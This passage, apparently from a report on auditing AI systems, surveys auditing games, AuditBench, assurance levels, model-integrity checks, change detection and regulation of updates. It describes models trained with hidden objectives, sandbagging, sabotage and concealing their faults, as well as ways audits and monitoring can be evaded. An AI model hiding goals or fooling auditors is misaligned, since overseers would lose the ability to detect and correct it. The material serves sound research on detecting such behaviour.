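Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in these shifts, and most are small. But shifts of a few percentage points are far larger than the 0.1 per cent that the auditor of the medical chatbot hoped to establish. They don't show that the 0.1 per cent is wrong, because they concern behaviour other than dangerous answers, but the auditor's calculation doesn't allow for such shifts.

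An auditor can test under ordinary names as well as their own and compare the results. That won't always work, because models can identify some authors from their writing style. Chiodo recommends sampling a model's behaviour when it has no sign that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that such sampling doesn't help people anticipate new problems. Auditors can use samples of real use to estimate how often known problems occur and deliberate tests to look for new ones.

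### Searching for hidden behaviour

Measuring how well auditors find hidden faults requires knowing what the faults are. Researchers therefore use *auditing games*, in which one group trains a fault into a model and another group looks for it.

In the best-known auditing game, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking, and then trained it not to reveal the objective when questioned. Four teams examined the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. In another 2025 game, run by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that were *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports both results and explains the main drawback of these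 games, which is that they need skilled people who can't play again once they know the answer.

AI auditors can repeat an audit as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes an agent that held hundreds of probing conversations with a model at once and found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours. Another agent wrote its own tests, 88 per cent of which measured what they should. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026), a person and an automated auditor worked together on five models. They identified all three that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company and raised no alarm about the two harmless ones. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so this was an easy version of the task.

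AuditBench is harder, and big enough to compare auditing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues trained language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, they used two methods of implanting it and two of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. Another AI, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the auditor and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

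Using only ordinary conversation, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its investigations. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent without looking inside the model. It used another AI to write the openings of many varied texts, had the audited model continue them, and gave the auditor the results. In a similar method, introduced by Marks and colleagues, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. This exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, because the users it invented kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped with that behaviour.

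Internal tools did help with some others. One model was sceptical of proposals to regulate AI, but only when discussing specific legislation. The auditor identified this in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, and in 14 with an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal values. But it succeeded in 15 with the best black-box tools.

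The internal tools helped mainly with the models that were easiest to audit, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained more thoroughly not to confess, these tools made the auditor slightly less successful. In the hardest group, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than about 2 percentage points.

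Sheshadri and colleagues found that auditors often had useful evidence and failed to use it. Sometimes a tool produced so much irrelevant material that it distracted the auditor from questions that would have worked. In other cases the auditor had a relevant clue but didn't work out what it meant. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems. A sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of programming competitions, but the auditor responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

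The best auditors now available would probably do better than these success rates, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the researchers chose it. But the rates also overstate how well an auditor would do in practice. The test allowed ten guesses, whereas a real auditor who reported ten possible faults would have to work out which existed. Implanting a single behaviour may also leave clearer traces inside a model than a fault that develops in ordinary training. There are also theoretical limits on what any inspection can find, even with every parameter available.

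### Explanations after the fact

The refused loan applicant wants one decision explained, and none of these searches would do that. An auditor can try to explain it afterwards, but a plausible explanation can be wrong. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that many black-box methods for finding what would have changed a decision fail to identify what caused it. Someone who knows how such a method works can also exploit it to make a harmful decision look harmless. Asking a language model to explain its own answer is no safer, because the explanation often doesn't match how the model reached that answer.

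Auditors can check an explanation by testing whether it predicts what the model does next. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automated system for doing this. It looks for odd behaviour in a model's ordinary answers, proposes a cause, edits the prompt to remove that cause and runs the model again.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to describe a short piece of code that picks a random number. The code's two inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". With inputs of 10 and 2, the result could be anything from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the system renamed the inputs "a" and "b" without changing the calculation. The original names had evidently caused the mistakes. A complete investigation of this kind costs one or two dollars and needs no access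 to the model's internals.

Karvonen and colleagues then used these experiments to test three internal tools: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the written descriptions of internal activity that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed. They gave another AI a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools made its predictions more accurate, although all three had helped in earlier auditing games. The written descriptions usually included both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but they included a causal link between the two for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that had a real effect.

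The experiment weakens the case for relying on internal tools to explain behaviour that nobody planted, although it used fairly small models. Failing to predict the result of an edited prompt is also no great handicap for an auditor who can query the model, since they can simply run the prompt. For now, these tools are better for finding possible explanations to test than for establishing why something happened, and an auditor should confirm any such explanation by changing the input and running the model again.

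Even a confirmed explanation may cover only part of the cause. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of their written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, and they treat only the measured effects of the edits as established. Some changes have no cause that a person could usefully state. For example, a small change of wording might change the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna.

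### Four levels of assurance

Most people who rely on an audit never see the evidence, so they need to know how much confidence that evidence justifies. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable systems. Each level includes the access auditors have at the levels below it. The costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Access and duration | Cost | Can detect | Cannot detect |
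|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a system, with filters on and off; some documents and interviews; a few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that need skilled prompting to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
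| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access; samples of training data and logs; decision records; interviews across departments; months at least | $1 million or more | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not examined; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; all training data; continuous monitoring; the right to examine any decision; several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; tampered hardware supplies |
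| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records; checks on hardware; unannounced inspections; several independent teams; continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The levels differ mainly in how much auditors trust the company. At AAL-1, they accept most of what it tells them. After three weeks of testing, they might conclude that they had found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's tests to check that it ran them as described, and verify that the model they are examining is the one customers use. At AAL-3, they watch major decisions as the company makes them. At AAL-4, they assume that the company may be trying hard to cheat, as a country might under an arms-control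 treaty.

When the proposal appeared in January 2026, only AAL-1 was achievable. The proposal recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all companies building such systems, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 looked infeasible, but the proposal suggested that both might become possible in 2027 with enough investment.

The levels apply to a company as a whole because an accurate audit of one system can mislead readers about the others. A company's public chatbot may be well controlled while its staff use a more capable internal version with fewer safeguards. Apollo Research spent four months at OpenAI, which is long enough for AAL-2, but an investigation of whether models undermine their controls can't show that the whole company is well run. A narrow investigation may still be better for someone with a specific question.

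### What remains opaque

Even an AAL-4 audit wouldn't require anyone to explain any of a model's outputs. It would give great confidence that a company was telling the truth about its models and keeping to agreed limits, but a company could do both without anyone understanding how those models work. Most of what auditors do also reduces uncertainty about a model's behaviour or its developer's conduct without making the model's workings much easier to follow.

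Auditors can still reduce opacity for particular people and purposes. They can reduce training opacity a little by examining the training data, which can partly explain why the network treats one district differently. They can also answer the applicant's most practical question, what would have changed the result, by altering the application and running it again. If lowering the share of income spent on debt from 40 to 35 per cent reduces the network's estimate of risk from 27 to 18 per cent, the applicant knows one change that would have brought the estimate below the bank's cut-off.

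That answer doesn't remove inference opacity, since the same reduction in debt might make no difference to the next applicant. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their work. Their explanations make claims about behaviour that experiments can test, but don't describe a model's internal calculations or the training data that produced the behaviour.

Better access can't give auditors knowledge that nobody has. Anthropic says it admits evaluators to close the gap between what they understand about its systems and what the company understands. If it succeeds, the evaluators will know as much about Claude as its developers, who can't fully explain it either.

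## How can an auditor tell what an update changed?

An audit's findings apply to the version of the model that the auditor examined. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that they can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them. An auditor who approves the bank's network in March and returns in May will want to know whether the network or anything else about the system has changed, and if so, what changed and why.

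An auditor can already tell whether the network is the same if the bank cooperates. Anyone who can send requests to an online model can often detect even small changes to it, for a few dollars a year or less. But nobody can yet explain in general why a large network's answers changed.

### Is this the model the auditor examined?

The simplest check uses a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file with a standard formula. Changing one parameter in the file produces a completely different hash. Nobody can work out the parameters from the hash, so the bank can publish it without revealing the network. The auditor calculates the hash in March, prints it in the audit report, and calculates it again in May from the file on the bank's server. If the two hashes match, the parameters are the same.

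A model usually comes with other files that affect its answers, such as its settings. A language model also has a tokenizer, which splits text into *tokens* (words or parts of words). The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard for listing the hashes of all these files under one digital signature. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company signs every model in its catalogue this way so customers can check that their copy is genuine.

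A hash can't show how different two models are, because rounding one parameter changes the hash as completely as retraining the whole network. It also proves little about a model running on someone else's computer, because a company could show the auditor one file and serve its customers from another.

Secure hardware can prevent that kind of switch. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory, called a *trusted execution environment*, that even the computer's operator can't read or alter. The processor calculates a hash of the program and settings it has loaded, then signs the hash with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. This signed statement is called an *attestation*. The person checking it also sends a new random number for the processor to include, so that the operator can't present an old attestation, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without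 Exposing the Model* (2026) explains.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to use attestations to link an audit to the model that customers use:

1. The developer encrypts the model and the auditor encrypts the test questions. Each checks the attestation of the sealed area before sending anything to it, and neither sees the other's material.
2. The processor runs the tests and signs a record of the result, together with the hashes of the model and the tests. The record goes into a public log.
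3. When the developer later loads a model to serve customers, another sealed area compares its hash with the one in the log, and stops if they differ.
4. A customer who asks a question gets the answer along with a signed record that ties it to that model and that test result.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was slow and expensive, mainly because it ran on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an unprotected graphics chip. They also had to round the parameters of their Llama model to fit it into the sealed memory. The rounded model scored 51.4 per cent on a standard knowledge test and the unrounded one 58.9 per cent, although another difference in the set-up contributed to the gap. Their design lets a developer audit a rounded version and deploy the full one, with proof that the rounded version came from the full one. The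 scores suggest that auditing a rounded version could give a misleading picture of the full one.

Overhead is no longer the main obstacle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that protection on NVIDIA's graphics chips adds less than 7 per cent overhead when running a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and almost none for one with 70 billion. Large models need several chips at once, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how newer systems also protect the links between chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* discusses how a provider could run a model with this kind of protection.

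But customers of the leading AI companies can't ask for an attestation. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google sells protected computing but doesn't offer it for requests to its Gemini models, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents such a service. Customers who did get attestations would still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

### Checking a service from its answers

If a company won't cooperate, an auditor can compare the answers of the company's model with those of a reference copy. This works for models such as Meta's Llama, whose parameters are public and which many companies run for paying customers.

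In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) prompted a reference copy of a Meta model and each company's version of it to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text, about ten times each. They counted how often two continuations had the same character in the same position. If continuations from the same source match each other more often than they match those from the other source, the two models probably differ. On models the researchers had altered themselves, the median detection rate was 77.4 per cent. In the summer of 2024, using audits that cost less than a dollar each, they found that 11 of 31 commercial services differed from Meta's originals, some about as much as an entirely different model would have.

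*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more sensitive test and tried it on five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. The test couldn't simply look for identical answers, because the same model can answer the same question differently. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the order of the calculations depends partly on how busy the server is. In one study, a model that always chose its highest-scoring token still gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 attempts.

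They first ran their own copy of the model on 2,000 prompts, with answers of up to 500 tokens. They did this once with the standard 16-bit numbers and three more times with different kinds of coarser rounding, which companies use to save money. They then fed every answer back through the 16-bit copy, which gives a score to each possible next token, and measured the gap between the highest score and the score of the token in the answer. If the answer continues with "refuse", which scores 8.9, and the highest-scoring token is "decline" at 9.1, the gap is 0.2. If the answer contains the highest-scoring token, the gap is 0. For each of the four set-ups, they used the average gap over all its answers as a benchmark.

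Karvonen and colleagues then sent the same 2,000 prompts to the five companies, collected about 500,000 tokens from each, and calculated each company's average gap in the same way. Groq's gap fell between the benchmarks for the 16-bit copy and a mild form of rounding, which was consistent with its claim to serve a model close to the original. Silicon Flow advertised an 8-bit model, and its gap was near the 8-bit benchmark. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra had larger gaps. The researchers investigated Cerebras and DeepInfra and found that both were using an older chat format with older standing instructions, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

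The test therefore detected a difference, but it couldn't distinguish an altered model from an unusual configuration. A dishonest company could also pass by serving the real model only when a customer asks for the highest-scoring token every time, which most customers don't. Auditors can test ordinary use if the company tells them the random numbers it used to choose among tokens. With these numbers, the method identified coarse 4-bit rounding almost perfectly from 300 tokens. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers providers that cheat by sending only some of their customers' requests to a cheaper model.

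All these tests require a reference copy, so an auditor working inside OpenAI or Anthropic could use them on GPT or Claude, but outsiders can't. In principle, a company could instead attach to each answer a mathematical proof that a particular model produced it. But Karvonen and colleagues cite estimates that producing the proof for one 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model would take about 18 days, after 23 days of preparation.

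### Has anything changed?

Even without a reference copy, an auditor can compare a service with its own past. The obvious method is to ask the same questions at regular intervals and track the score. This is easy for the bank's network, because the bank can keep 10,000 old applications and run them through it every night. An auditor can then investigate whenever the estimates change.

Language models are more expensive to monitor this way. The DailyBench project ran a set of standard tests on five of them four times a day, and stopped after 40 days because the tests cost $5 a day. A model's total score can also stay the same after an update that changes which questions it gets wrong.

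Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper method. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some services will report the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record these figures. They average them over ten replies from an earlier period and ten from a later one, and calculate:

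S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later replies, and n is the number of tokens. If one token's average moves from −0.5 to −0.6 and another's from −1.2 to −1.0, S is 0.15. To see whether chance could explain a result this large, they shuffle the 20 replies between the two periods many times and recalculate S each time.

Prompting a model with the letter "x" could reveal a change in how it writes code or answers medical questions, because fine-tuning typically alters all of a model's parameters slightly, which affects its response to almost any prompt. Gao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on computer code detectably changed how it continued Wikipedia articles. An auditor might therefore notice that someone had trained a hidden trigger into a model, even without knowing what the trigger was.

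Only 23 per cent of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a method that needs only the reply itself. The method searches for *border inputs*, prompts on which the model's two highest-scoring tokens are practically tied, so that the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the parameters is likely to break the tie, after which the model gives the same token every time.

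Even if nothing has changed, three replies to such a prompt will all agree one time in four, just as three coin tosses do, so testing a single prompt would often give a false alarm. With five prompts, the chance that all five ties appear broken is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000.

The table compares the methods for an auditor who checks a service every hour and pays the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1. The last column gives the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen altered model as more changed than an unaltered one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

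| Method | Requests per hour | Cost per year | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 100 | $332 | 0.88 |
| Gao and colleagues' comparison of texts | 25 | $146 | 0.67 |
| Log probabilities | 1 | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Border inputs | 15 | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The figure for border inputs comes from a later experiment with more models, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. In that experiment, the best other method that used only replies cost $67 a year and scored 0.88. Many of the alterations were very small, and some were fine-tuning on a single example, so these methods should detect a typical update more reliably than they did in these tests.

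An hourly test runs 8,760 times a year, so a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce about 88 false alarms. When Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities to monitor 189 commercial services for more than four months, they reported a change only if S rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They still found 37 suspected changes. All but three were in models whose parameters are public, where customers might expect the most stability. They found none in the 19 OpenAI services they monitored.

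They also asked some of the providers about suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Using border inputs, the researchers later found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services over 23 days. Together AI's public log confirmed one of these, showing that the provider had started sending requests for a model made by Mistral to an entirely different model. Most of the other suspected changes remain unconfirmed, so nobody knows how many were false alarms.

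A provider can make monitoring harder. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens for GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter, which makes each check more expensive. A provider could also recognise the monitoring prompts and keep its replies to them constant. Monitoring may also miss changes that nobody tried to hide. A new filter that blocks only questions about medicines wouldn't affect the reply to "x", and neither would a fault on servers the test never reached. In 2025, faults at Anthropic that affected up to 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went undetected for weeks.

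An alarm doesn't show that the change matters. Installing new graphics chips might set it off, and so might an update that makes the model dangerous. These methods are mainly useful for deciding when to run more expensive tests.

### What changed, and why?

If the bank kept the old version of the model, an auditor can run the same applications through both versions, find the applicants whose estimates changed, and group them by age, district or type of job.

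A provider could also prove how it made the update. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes that the provider publish a hash of the original model before fine-tuning, and record hashes for each block of the calculation. Neighbouring blocks must agree, so a false entry in one would clash with the next, and the chain leads back to the original parameters and the customer's training data. An auditor could then be sure that the April version came from training the March version on the records the bank named. But this would hardly reduce training opacity, because nobody could explain how those records had led to the new parameters.

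To explain a changed decision, an auditor would need what Hatherley calls a *bi-factual explanation*, which compares two outcomes that both happened, such as a loan refusal in March and an approval in April. Most explanations that compare outcomes are counterfactual. They explain why a bank refused a loan rather than granting it, when only the refusal happened. The idea of a bi-factual explanation comes from *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018), which formally defines it as a pair. Each half gives the relevant facts of one case and the part of the causal model that connects them to the outcome. The explanation must also tell the person asking something they didn't already know.

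The three-parameter loan model shows what a complete bi-factual explanation looks like. The applicant has two missed payments and spends 40 per cent of income on debt:

Version 1: z = −4 + (0.9 × 2) + (3 × 0.4) = −1.0, so p ≈ 27 per cent

Version 2: z = −4 + (0.5 × 2) + (3 × 0.4) = −1.8, so p ≈ 14 per cent

The applicant's details are the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. The whole drop of 0.8 in z comes from the weight on missed payments, which fell by 0.4 and applies twice.

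Nobody can split up the large network's estimate this neatly. An auditor could fit a simple formula to each version for applicants similar to this one, as LIME does, and subtract one formula from the other. But both formulas are approximations, so the difference between them can be mostly error. Suppose debt adds 10 percentage points to the risk in the March formula and 6 in the April formula, and each figure could be wrong by 3 points either way. The true change in debt's contribution could then be anything from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 2.

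Hatherley makes the same objection in general terms. Bi-factual explanations of opaque models would only approximate the change in reasoning, and a plausible but wrong one could lead users to trust a bad output. They would also add to what busy doctors have to read. An auditor has more time and can test an explanation by changing the input and running both versions again. The objection is therefore stronger against showing these explanations to users than against auditors using them as leads. Researchers have done little to develop them for either purpose.

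### Comparing two versions from the inside

*Model diffing* looks for differences between the internal features of two versions. Its main tool is the *crosscoder*, which works like a sparse autoencoder but learns a single list of features that has to rebuild the internal values of both versions. Each feature has a separate strength for each version, and researchers often compare the two with a ratio:

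r = new / (old + new)

A feature with a strength of 0.8 in both versions has a ratio of 0.5, so it is shared. One with a strength of 0.02 in the old version and 0.9 in the new has a ratio of about 0.98, which suggests that the update created it.

*Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) used this approach to predict the side effects of fine-tuning and of "unlearning", in which developers train a model to lose certain knowledge. The researchers ran about 200 million tokens of general text through the original model and the altered one, and recorded the internal values of both at one layer. They left out any text from the fine-tuning data or their later tests, so that the comparison wouldn't favour the differences they expected. They then trained a crosscoder on the two sets of values, estimated how much each feature contributed to each model, and classified it as belonging to the original, the altered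 version or both. The results suggested that fine-tuning and unlearning had gradually weakened or removed some of the original model's features.

With that finding, an auditor could look up what the lost features represented and test those subjects first. But crosscoders make errors in both directions. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports that many of the features crosscoders identify as belonging to one version represent concepts that both versions have. An auditor could waste days investigating a "new" feature that the old version already had.

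*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by reserving some features for each model from the start. It also extends the method to models with different designs, which matters because a company's next model is often not a fine-tuned copy of its last. *Transcoder Adapters* finds that many of the reserved features still represent concepts the two models share.

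Crosscoders also miss real changes. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), existing ones aren't sensitive enough to find the subtle internal shifts produced by fine-tuning on a narrow subject. That is a serious weakness, because narrow fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o recommend enslaving humanity. *Delta-Crosscoder* proposes a version designed for such cases. Researchers who already knew about that misbehaviour have used model diffing to study its causes, but an auditor usually doesn't know what to look for. A feature that activates only in response to a hidden trigger may also never activate on general text, however much the auditor uses.

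Even a correctly identified feature is only part of an explanation. Suppose a crosscoder shows that the bank's new network has a feature for the applicant's district. The auditor can suppress that feature and run the application again. If the estimate rises from 14 per cent most of the way back to 27, the feature contributed to the change for this applicant. The auditor still won't know why training created the feature, or whether it affects other applicants in the same way.

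### Making updates easier to follow

Developers can also help auditors by documenting each update. Hatherley suggests *update cards*, short notes for users on how a new version differs from the last. In its card for April, the bank might report that self-employed borrowers now make up 30 per cent of the training records, up from 12, and that the error rate has fallen overall but risen for applicants under 25.

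Hatherley doubts that a model card for each new version would help much. If a model changes every other day, nobody could write a useful card each time, and users might not have time to read it. Hatherley's main objection, which is also the strongest, is that a card describes the general characteristics of a new version and not how its reasoning differs, so it wouldn't tell a loan officer why a particular estimate moved. Software can recalculate error rates automatically for every version, so frequent cards are more practical than Hatherley suggests, at least for the numbers. The cards would also be more useful to auditors than to loan officers, because they show which groups to test first. Adding the version's hash would let an auditor check that the card describes the model in use.

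Another option is to train each new version for a high compatibility score, so that less changes. Hatherley objects that this tends to give up some of the improvement and requires knowing the right answers, which the bank never learns for the people it refused. The bank could instead measure how often the two versions agree, but a model trained to agree with its predecessor would also keep its predecessor's mistakes.

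Compatibility leaves fewer changes to explain, but it doesn't make the remaining ones easier to explain. It can also hide a change, because two versions may give the same answer for different reasons. If the old network rejected an applicant because of debt and the new one does so because of the applicant's district, the decision is the same, but a regulator would want to know that the reason had changed.

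Given these limits, Hatherley concludes that interpretable models may often be the best choice for high-stakes decisions until better methods exist. This is good advice for loans, where such models can predict about as well as opaque ones. An auditor could compare the March and April versions by reading two short formulas. A language model has no interpretable substitute, so the auditor has to rely on testing both versions and treat any explanation of the difference as a hypothesis.

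## When does a changed model need a new audit?

Comparing two versions of a model takes time, so someone has to decide which updates to test. Suppose an outside auditor needs six weeks to examine the bank's network, and the bank retrains the network every Monday. By the time the auditor's report appears, the bank has retrained the network six times. Auditing every version would mean starting another six-week audit each week. But if nobody audits the later versions, people will keep relying on conclusions that may become less accurate with each update.

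Any workable rule therefore has to allow some changes without a new audit. Lawmakers, regulators and researchers have all tried to specify which ones. They differ on what to compare a new version with, which matters because many small changes can add up to a large one.

### Substantial modification in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for *high-risk* systems, including those that score people's credit, screen job applicants or form part of certain medical devices. Before such a system goes on sale, its provider, usually the developer, must complete a *conformity assessment* to check that it meets the requirements for things such as training data, human oversight and accuracy.

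A *substantial modification* is a later change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The modified system needs a new assessment under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, and counts as a new system under Recital 128. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

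Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, applies this definition to an imaginary retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. (The paper belongs to a series that had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.) If the retailer starts using the system to pick employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds a tool that analyses videos of candidates, it has probably made a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify:

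- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies, not only entry-level ones.
- It retrains the system on the past twelve months of applications, and performance shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- It adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one, which makes a significant difference to accuracy.

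Whether a changed model needs a new audit depends partly on which changes the provider foresaw in the original assessment. Schnurr points out that this gives providers a strategic choice, because the more changes they include in the first assessment, the fewer will later count as unforeseen. The Act also exempts changes to systems that keep learning in use, if the provider determined and documented those changes in advance. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes require a new assessment. Schnurr suggests including examples of changes that do and don't, as EU guidance on medical software already does.

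Broad assessments are more worrying because providers carry them out themselves for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including lending and hiring. The developer of a loan model can therefore decide which future changes to foresee, judge whether an update goes beyond them, and do any reassessment itself. Authorities can examine its documents afterwards, and the Commission can later require outside assessment for these uses. For now, a substantial modification to a loan model would require a new assessment but not an outside audit.

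Article 72 of the Act also requires providers to monitor a system after sale, collecting and analysing data on its performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the requirements. Monitoring can reveal problems that arise without any update, such as the change in patients that disrupted the University of Michigan Hospital's sepsis model.

Post-market monitoring can also reveal problems that start in a different system. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one model scores patients' risk before surgery and another detects signs of deterioration afterwards, with a more sensitive alarm for high-risk patients. A planned update makes the risk scores more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm's developer tested it with the old scores, so it may now work less well even though nobody has changed it. Neither provider has necessarily made a substantial modification. Article 72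 tells providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems "where relevant", which gives them a reason to look for this kind of failure.

The bank doesn't have to comply with the high-risk requirements yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring. For AI in products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment didn't postpone the parts of the Act that contain the articles on reassessment and monitoring, but those articles have little effect until the high-risk requirements apply.

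Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The bank could therefore keep an old loan model outside these rules for years, as long as each change seemed minor.

### Updates approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, lets developers seek approval for updates in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the developer will build, test and release them, and assess their likely effects. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* specifies that the testing method must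 include acceptance criteria set in advance, and that the assessment must cover both benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the developer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each.

A plan for a sepsis model might allow retraining every three months on recent records from the same hospitals. Each new version would have to detect at least 85 per cent of sepsis cases in a fresh test, without giving more false alarms than the plan allows. If a new version failed, the old one would stay in use. The plan would not cover extending the model to children, so the developer would have to go back to the FDA for that change.

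*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a disease in which the lungs become scarred. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for *sensitivity*, the share of patients with the disease whom the device identifies, and *specificity*, the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears. No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test sets. The developers also had to show that the update was not inferior to the previous version for particular groups of patients.

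Most developers don't have such a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found one for 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024, or about 17 per cent. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. The count covers only that year, and *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* puts the total authorised by mid-2025 at more than 1,247. The share with a plan may have risen since the FDA issued its 2025 guidance. A developer without a plan may need a new application for a change that a plan could have covered, which gives the developer a reason not to update an ageing model.

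The FDA's approach has an important advantage over self-assessment in the EU because an outsider reviews the limits before the developer knows which update it will want to release. But the limits mostly concern the device's overall performance, so an updated device can meet all of them and still give a patient a different diagnosis that nobody can explain.

### Telling users about permitted changes

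Ferrario and Hatherley propose a lower threshold for updates that are permissible but could still confuse users. If an update crosses it, the provider would have to tell users about the change, but the system would not need a new assessment.

The provider first draws up a *profile*, which lists the properties that matter for the system's use and how to measure each one. They might include accuracy, security and how well human oversight works. The measurements at time t form a list, m(t), and a rule L converts that list into a level:

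T(t) = L(m(t))

In the simplest example, the profile contains only accuracy, and boundaries at 0.68 and 0.9 divide it into three levels. If accuracy falls from 0.97 to 0.92, the system stays in the top level, but a fall to 0.89 moves it down a level and triggers escalation, such as a reassessment or a return to the previous version. Ferrario and Hatherley prefer levels to a sliding scale because small fluctuations on a sliding scale could keep prompting reviews. Levels don't fully solve this, since a system whose accuracy hovered around 0.9 would keep crossing the boundary.

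For updates that leave the level unchanged, the provider applies another test:

tell users if Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

Here t₀ is when the system first went into use, tᵢ is the time of the latest update, Δ measures how far apart the two lists are, and ε is the threshold. The simplest version of Δ adds up the differences and ignores their direction. Suppose the bank tracks its network's accuracy, its approval rate for applicants under 25, and how often loan officers overrule it. These were 90, 40 and 5 per cent at first and are now 91, 35 and 6 per cent:

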